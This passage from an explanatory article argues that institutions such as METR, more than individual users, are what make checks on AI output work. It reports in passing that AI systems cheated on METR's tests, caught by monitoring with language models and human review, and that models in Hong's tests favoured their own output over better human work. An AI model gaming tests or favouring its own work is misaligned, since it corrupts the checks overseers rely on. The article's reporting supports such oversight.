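These difficulties suggest that institutions and tools matter more than individual ability. Few people test their own drinking water, because a water company and a regulator do it for them. Checks on AI could work the same way. If a chatbot gives 1,000 people the same wrong answer and each checks one answer in 100, any one person has a 1 per cent chance of checking that one. But at least one of them almost certainly will, and a good reporting system could then warn the rest.

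Individuals also lack access to some evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's progress, saying it could help other developers. METR's team could examine this evidence because it had an agreement with the company, but even an outsider with a perfect memory couldn't check METR's conclusions.

But people still have to run the institutions. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for AI systems that cheated on its tests, and then several people review the suspicious cases. Someone also has to decide what to test and notice when a test has stopped working. Handing those jobs to AI too would be risky for now, since the models in Hong's tests preferred their own output to better work by people.

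Institutions like these don't need everyone to be an expert, but they do need some people who know a subject very well, and programmers who learn with AI may get less practice at finding errors. The institutions also depend to some extent on ordinary users. The 1,000 people in the example are safe only if the one who checks the wrong answer recognizes the error and reports it.
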